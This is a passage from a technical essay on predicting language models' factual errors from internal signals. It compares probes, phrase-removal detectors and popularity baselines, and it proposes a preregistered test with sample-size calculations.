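$$\text{extended:}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 v + \beta_3 s$$

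The signal's added value is the improvement on held-out questions, both in AUROC and in log loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Lower log loss is better. Unlike AUROC, it also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low.

A signal can have a good AUROC and add nothing. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about famous buildings and 200 about obscure ones. Enrichment is weak for 10% of the famous buildings and 90% of the obscure ones:

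| Buildings | Enrichment | Wrong answers | Right answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Strong | 18 | 162 | 10% |
| Famous | Weak | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Obscure | Strong | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Obscure | Weak | 108 | 72 | 60% |

Enrichment is weak for 110 of the 140 errors and 90 of the 260 correct answers, so weak enrichment predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.72. But among famous buildings, the error rate is the same whether enrichment is weak or strong, and this is also true among buildings that aren't famous.

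Now suppose that an extraction signal flags half of the errors and a fifth of the correct answers, in both groups of buildings. Its AUROC is only 0.65. To keep the example simple, popularity is the whole baseline, and the held-out questions have the same proportions as the training questions:

| Forecast based on | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 0.647 | 0.50 |
| Enrichment | 0.555 | 0.72 |
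| Extraction | 0.600 | 0.65 |
| Popularity | 0.499 | 0.77 |
| Popularity and enrichment | 0.499 | 0.77 |
| Popularity and extraction | 0.465 | 0.83 |

The extraction signal looks worse by itself, but it is the one worth measuring.

In real data, the baseline should allow for a curved relationship between confidence and the risk of error. The risk may fall steeply as confidence rises from 0.9 to 1 but hardly at all between 0.3 and 0.5. If the baseline can't fit that curve, a mechanistic signal that merely tracks confidence can seem to add information.

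No published study appears to have run this full test on factual recall, with both confidence and popularity in the baseline. Yuksekgonul and colleagues came close by combining SAT Probe with confidence, but left popularity out of the combination.

### Removing the misleading phrase

Tong and colleagues ran a related test on a method based on a different account of errors, in which phrases in the question pull the model towards competing answers. In their example, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The correct answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, perhaps because it links him more strongly with the record label.

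If this account is right, removing the misleading phrase should let the correct answer recover. Removing the decisive phrase behind a correct answer should only leave the model unsure. To measure this, they compare the model's answer $y_c$ with an alternative $y_a$:

$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x), \qquad u_s = m(x) - m(x \setminus s).$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer, $x$ is the question, and $x \setminus s$ is the question with the two-word phrase $s$ neutralised. The method deletes the phrase with the largest effect, in either direction, and measures the effects of the remaining phrases again. A logistic regression then combines these effects with the model's internal states.

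These are the AUROC values on Llama 3.1 8B. The ScientistQA questions are ones for which a separate check showed that the model had the relevant knowledge:

| Method | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary probe on a middle layer | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Phrase removal | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The phrase-removal detector used an alternative answer, which users don't normally have. On TriviaQA, one of the two candidates was always correct, though the detector had no information about which one. Without the alternative, its AUROC fell to about 0.87 on ScientistQA and 0.90 on TriviaQA, but on a slightly different sample of questions.

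Most of the lead over the ordinary probe also came from something other than removing phrases. A classifier that used only undisturbed internal states, but for both candidate answers, already scored 0.89 on ScientistQA. Tong and colleagues measured how much the changes caused by removing phrases added to those states, both on new scientists and on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, with no retraining:

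| Model | New scientists: without → with removal | Other subjects: without → with removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.85 → 0.90 |
| Mistral | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.83 |
| Qwen | 0.76 → 0.85 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

For Llama and Mistral, removing a phrase improved detection only slightly on familiar kinds of question but considerably more on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the format of their city questions. On the new subjects, a complete detector scored 0.05 to 0.11 lower when it removed random phrases instead of phrases chosen by their effect. The full method takes a lot of computation, however, because it scores about 76 versions of the prompt and answer for each question. This took 2.7 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, or 1.7 seconds with a shortcut that tests fewer phrases.

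### The case for a plain probe

So far, mechanistic knowledge has helped most when the questions changed and nobody had scored answers of the new kind for correctness. On familiar questions, an ordinary probe often does about as well. For example, a company whose model answers customers' questions in one language might have thousands of scored answers. It can fit a linear probe to stored activations in minutes, try every layer, and use the probe to flag likely errors before the model answers, with almost no extra computation. If the questions change, the company can score a few hundred new answers and retrain the probe.

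A plain probe also covers any relation in its training data, without marked constraints or a separate causal search for each relation. That extra work is hard to justify for a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC. Using the model's confidence takes even less work and requires no training, so it makes sense to start there and add a probe only if it improves the forecast.

Users who can't access a model's activations, as is usual with commercial models, can only use black-box methods. These methods work best when the model is uncertain and its answers vary, and they often miss associated hallucinations.

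For those errors, checking the answer against a trustworthy source is better, if one exists. Tong and colleagues gave a fact-checking model the scientists' full profiles and had it compare the two candidate answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on all of ScientistQA, compared with 0.79 for phrase removal.

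## What does a successful or failed forecast show about the mechanism?

The fact-checking model that reached an AUROC of 0.99 had no access to Llama's internal states. It ranked the errors almost perfectly and revealed nothing about how Llama made them. A good forecast from an internal signal can be just as uninformative. The argument from such a forecast to the mechanism runs as follows:

1. A particular step, such as subject enrichment, decides whether the model gets a fact right.
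2. A measurement of that step should therefore forecast errors.
3. The measurement does forecast errors.
4. So the account of that step is more likely to be true.

How much more likely depends on what else could have produced the same result. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{account}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{account})}{P(\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{account})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{rival})}.$$

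Suppose the rival explanation is that models make more errors about obscure subjects, and that weak enrichment occurs alongside obscurity but doesn't cause the errors. On a random set of questions, a good AUROC might have a 90% probability under either explanation. The last fraction is then 1, so a successful forecast does not change the odds.

When a researcher compares only subjects that are equally well known, the signal might still have a 70% chance of working if the account is right, but only a 10% chance if the rival is. Success would then multiply the odds in favour of the account by seven, and failure would divide them by three. These probabilities are invented, but the same AUROC can be strong evidence in one test and worthless in another. The excess criterion is an extreme case of a worthless test, because its predictions follow from algebra and so have a probability of 1 under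 every account.

### Signals that predict errors without causing them

Low popularity is the most obvious common cause of a weak signal and a wrong answer. Comparing subjects with similar page views only partly controls for it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often entities occur in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Wikipedia popularity had an average rank correlation of about 0.76 with these counts. Squaring that figure gives 0.58, so about 42% of the variation in exposure remains among subjects with similar Wikipedia popularity.

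Two equally famous subjects can also differ in how often the training text connects them with the fact in question. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that correctness is more closely related to how often the subject and the true answer appear together than to the popularity of either. Because this count requires the true answer, it can't be used to forecast errors, but a researcher can use it as a control after grading the model's answers.

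Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the activity of Gemma's unknown-entity features and the probability of the tokens in a name. The idea that these features simply respond to improbable strings of tokens is therefore easier to dismiss than some other rival explanations.

### True accounts that forecast badly

A failed forecast is ambiguous too, because the researcher may have measured the right step badly. Suppose a signal has a bell-shaped distribution among errors and another among correct answers, with equal spread and with means $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

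$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is 1.5, AUROC is 0.86. If three quarters of the variance in the researcher's readings is noise, $d$ falls to 0.75 and AUROC to 0.70. A logit-lens reading from an early layer could easily be that noisy.

A forecast may also fail even though the measurement is accurate, because the step works equally well for right and wrong answers. This seems to happen with associated hallucinations and with Huang and colleagues' early-layer variables. The poor forecast is then evidence against the claim that the step determines whether the answer is right, but the model may still use the step.

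### Forecasts that separate enrichment from extraction

More specific forecasts could distinguish the two failures. If enrichment fails for a subject as a whole, the model should get most other questions about that subject wrong, and rephrasing the question should seldom help. If extraction fails, the model should get most other questions about the subject right, and rephrasing should often help. Combining the two tests gives four possible patterns:

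| | Rephrasing seldom helps | Rephrasing often helps |
|---|---|---|
| Most other questions about the subject wrong | Failed enrichment | A wording that blocks recall of many facts |
| Most other questions about the subject right | One fact missing or learned wrongly | Failed extraction |

No published study appears to have tested these predictions on errors that researchers had first sorted with an internal signal. The most relevant evidence comes from two experiments that changed one part of the prompt and then looked for where a repair would work.

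Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions about 500 entities, once with a common name and once with a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for one video game. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. When they copied the vector at the end of the common name into the prompt with the alias, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, nearly the whole difference.

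Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained Pythia-410M on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y", and then changed the wording of the request. The model could complete the original sentence for nearly every country, but it never gave the right capital after "- Capital of X:". When they replaced the vector just before the answer in the failed prompt with one from the successful wording, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect.

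A bad name could be repaired at the name's position, and a bad request could be repaired at the last position. The recall account predicts this result. Popularity doesn't explain it, because both experiments kept the entity and the fact the same. But the experiments used different models of modest size, and neither began with a forecast.

Jang and colleagues also found that a vector taken from a question about a currency repaired questions about capitals almost as well (94.6%), so the failing prompts lacked something more general than the choice of attribute. When they trained the model on five relations together, the list wording failed for nearly all facts in four of them. Someone who used only that wording would see the model get most questions about a country wrong and might conclude that enrichment had failed. Testing the predictions therefore requires asking about other relations in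 varied wordings.

### What counts as a successful rephrasing?

Kim and colleagues found that about 62–64% of errors had at least one variant of the prompt that produced the right answer. It would be wrong to count all of these as failed extraction, because the median share of rephrasings that worked was only 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama. With enough attempts, luck alone can produce a correct answer. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts,

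$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

and a 79% chance in thirty. A fair test would count how many rephrasings work and compare that with asking the original question again the same number of times.

Jang and colleagues found that success depended mainly on how many of the prompt's final words matched the training sentence. Across sixteen wordings, accuracy was 2% when only the last word matched and 97% when the last four did. A test that rephrases the prompt but keeps the same ending may therefore miss a failure of extraction.

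Studies seem to disagree about how much the wording of a question matters. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in overall performance in 104 tests. But overall performance can stay the same if a new wording corrects some answers and makes as many others wrong. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions and found that neutral changes of wording significantly affected the accuracy of all of them. A request to be concise lowered the accuracy of one Qwen model by 26.5 percentage points and raised that of an IBM model by 14.8.

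Some apparent repairs only change the format of a model's answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards, according to an exact-match test. About 77% of the new answers failed the test only because of their format or length. A prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the 300, and a researcher could have wrongly counted all of these as repaired extraction.

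Even when rephrasing never helps, the model could still contain the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but didn't generate it once in 1,000 attempts. Another useful test is to supply relevant information. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025), majority voting and extra thinking each corrected the answers to under 7% of the questions that models always got wrong. Adding background knowledge corrected 20% of them on a medical exam. That difference suggests missing knowledge, though most of the answers stayed wrong even with the added information.

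### A forecast across models

The account also makes a prediction about which models an enrichment signal should suit. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, another version of their study, sorted errors by a different rule. They counted an error as failed enrichment if the true object never ranked in the top 1% of tokens in the lens reading of any MLP output at the subject. Applying the earlier formula for the highest expected AUROC to their shares gives:

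| Model | Accuracy | Errors from failed enrichment | Highest expected AUROC for an enrichment signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50% | 22.1% | 0.61 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25% | 30.2% | 0.65 |
| GPT-J 6B | 27% | 67.3% | 0.84 |

Pythia and GPT-J get similar numbers of questions right, so a general measure of difficulty gives little reason to expect a large gap between them. If the shares are correct, an enrichment signal could predict errors much better on GPT-J than on Pythia. But if the lens works badly on GPT-J, the high share may be an artefact and the advantage should disappear. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison. The shares are also uncertain, since the earlier sorting rule assigned 31.9% of Llama-2's errors to the early site. Yu and colleagues' finding that late-site errors are less robust to noise doesn't settle the matter either, because adding noise to a name is not the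 same as rephrasing a question.

The same paper trained models to strengthen the right answer in MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong one in attention outputs. Llama-2 then answered 47.6% of rephrased questions from Natural Questions correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers applied both repairs together, but applying them separately would test the mechanism more precisely, because strengthening MLP outputs should mainly correct enrichment failures.

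### What the usual controls rule out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing equally popular subjects | The signal only tracks measured popularity | Exposure that page views miss, and links between subject and answer |
| Training the same probe on shuffled labels | The probe is so flexible that it would score well on any labels | Popularity and every other real pattern in the data |
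| Changing the signal inside the model | The model ignores the signal | Side effects of the change, and other routes to the same answer |

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between the questions and the errors, including the link with popularity, so a probe can outperform one trained on shuffled labels just by detecting famous names. A stricter control would shuffle labels only among questions with the same relation and similarly popular subjects. A probe trained on those labels could still learn how error rates vary with relation and popularity, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from something else.

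Interventions also need a control with shuffled labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied models that had followed a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question and then explained their answer. In one model, a direction identified the hint almost perfectly and changed the explanation more than a random direction did. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61–76% of that effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on what the direction represented.

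The effect of changing a feature also depends on the size of the change. Che and Li tested the known-entity and unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues had found, which separated known from unknown names with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. When they artificially set the unknown-entity feature to a very high value, the share of questions that Gemma declined rose from 33% to 79%. When they set it to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

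To measure how much a feature contributes at ordinary values, Che and Li compare a prompt $c_0$ with a matched prompt $c_1$ on which the behaviour is more common. They copy the feature's value $Z_1$ from $c_1$ into $c_0$ and calculate

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\bigr]}{\text{natural difference in behaviour}},$$

where $Y$ is the behaviour and $Z_0$ the feature's original value in $c_0$. A result of 1 means that the feature reproduces the whole difference. For declining to answer, the two features scored 0.12 and 0.05, and neither effect was clearly above zero. In the alias experiment, copying the known-entity feature alone changed accuracy by −0.2 points, compared with 10.6 for the whole vector. The subject's vector therefore affected whether Gemma answered correctly, but this feature seems to have been a by-product.

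*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between detection and control. A direction in Gemma's activations perfectly separated 50 invented entities from 50 real ones, but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers instead of fewer.

However, a model may use a signal even if intervening on it has little effect. Che and Li found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that illustrates this. Copying the direction's value into a prompt reproduced 89% of the difference in declined questions, but replacing it with the value from a known name removed only 7%, perhaps because the model had other routes to the same behaviour. Researchers should therefore test both whether adding the signal produces the behaviour and whether removing it stops the behaviour.

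### Standards for a registered test

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about the cause of a model's errors requires a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. Many current explanations don't meet this standard. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends also setting numerical thresholds before the analysis.

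A few recent interpretability studies have registered their tests. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which looks for intermediate results inside models that solve math problems, labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory or post hoc. One predicted gain came out at 6.4 points, below the registered threshold of 8.25, and the paper reports the result as unclear. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated explanations of neurons, added its outcomes to the registration file without editing the original rules. No published study appears to have registered a forecast of factual errors based on a model's internal mechanisms.

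Such a test is practical with existing tools. OLMo would be a good choice of model because researchers can count how often each subject occurs in its training data, and KEEN could serve as the enrichment signal. The registration might look like this:

| Item | What the researchers fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Signal | KEEN's weights, fitted on a separate set of subjects |
| Position and layers | The last token of the name, in three layers centred three quarters of the way up |
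| Direction | A lower score means a higher risk of error |
| Threshold | The score that flags 10% of correct answers in a development set |
| Test questions | 1,400 new subjects, with five new relations each |
| Marking | A list of accepted answers, applied by graders who can't see the scores |
| Baseline | Training-data counts for the subject, and the type of question |
| Main result | The gain in AUROC when KEEN is added to the baseline |

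The baseline deliberately excludes confidence because low confidence may result from weak enrichment, and adjusting for it could hide a real effect. A test of the mechanism must adjust for popularity, which may cause both weak enrichment and errors. Researchers should report the gain over confidence separately, since it matters for building a useful detector. That practical comparison should also include an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt. The probe may detect the same enrichment after attention has moved the information there, so equal performance would not be evidence against the account.

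They should also ask each question in ten rephrasings with different final words. An error would count as failed enrichment if the model got at least three of the four other questions about the subject wrong and answered correctly on at most one rephrasing. It would count as failed extraction if the model got at least three of the other questions right and answered correctly on at least five rephrasings. Errors that fit neither pattern would form a separate group. This sorting uses the true answers but not KEEN, so it doesn't determine in advance how KEEN will score each group.

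Finally, the researchers would repeat the alias experiment with 1,000 pairs of names. They would copy the whole vector in one run and only the component that KEEN uses in another. A direction fitted to shuffled labels would serve as a control.

### How many questions does the test need?

A formula from Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC $A$ based on $n_e$ errors and $n_c$ correct answers:

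$$\text{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_e-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_e\,n_c}},$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.70 with 200 errors and 200 correct answers, $Q_1$ is 0.538, $Q_2$ is 0.576 and the standard error is 0.026. The 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.75, so a competing predictor with an AUROC of 0.72 could easily be no better.

Testing both predictors on the same questions helps, because a lucky set of questions tends to raise both scores. The standard error of the difference is

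$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2r\,\text{SE}_1\,\text{SE}_2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. With separate sets of questions, $r$ is 0 and the standard error is 0.036. If $r$ is 0.8 on shared questions, it falls to 0.016. A gain of 0.02 is still only 1.2 standard errors, so 200 errors are too few even for a paired comparison.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.02 at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 5,200 errors and as many correct answers with separate sets, or about 1,040 of each with paired data. However, five questions about the same subject are not fully independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, the paired requirement rises by a factor of roughly $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$, to about 1,870 of each. The proposed 7,000 questions would be enough if the model got between about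 27% and 73% of them wrong.

### Which results would count against the account?

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| KEEN's gain is clearly above zero and larger for failed enrichment than for failed extraction, and copying its component improves accuracy | Strong support for the account and for KEEN as a measure of enrichment |
| The 95% interval for the gain lies entirely below 0.02 | KEEN adds little beyond exposure and question type, which counts against the account |
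| The gain is just as large for failed extraction | KEEN measures something other than enrichment |
| Copying the whole vector improves accuracy, but copying KEEN's component does not | Enrichment may matter, but KEEN detects a by-product |
| The common name improves accuracy, but copying its whole vector does not | The subject's state at those layers doesn't decide success |
| The interval for the gain includes both zero and 0.02 | The test is inconclusive |

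The test also needs a check that the measurement works. KEEN should first predict accuracy on new subjects with familiar relations, as it did in Gottesman and Geva's experiments. If it fails there, a poor result on new relations would be weak evidence about enrichment. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* applied a similar rule, classing one of its registered tests as unscorable because its sanity check did no better than always choosing the most common label.

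Eftekharizadeh recommends treating any failed control as "not established", because the model may use a route the researchers didn't test. This is right for a small or exploratory study. But if the measurement passes its check, the sample is large enough and the gain is still close to zero, the registered prediction has failed. Defenders of the account could then propose another layer or signal, but they would have to test it on new questions.
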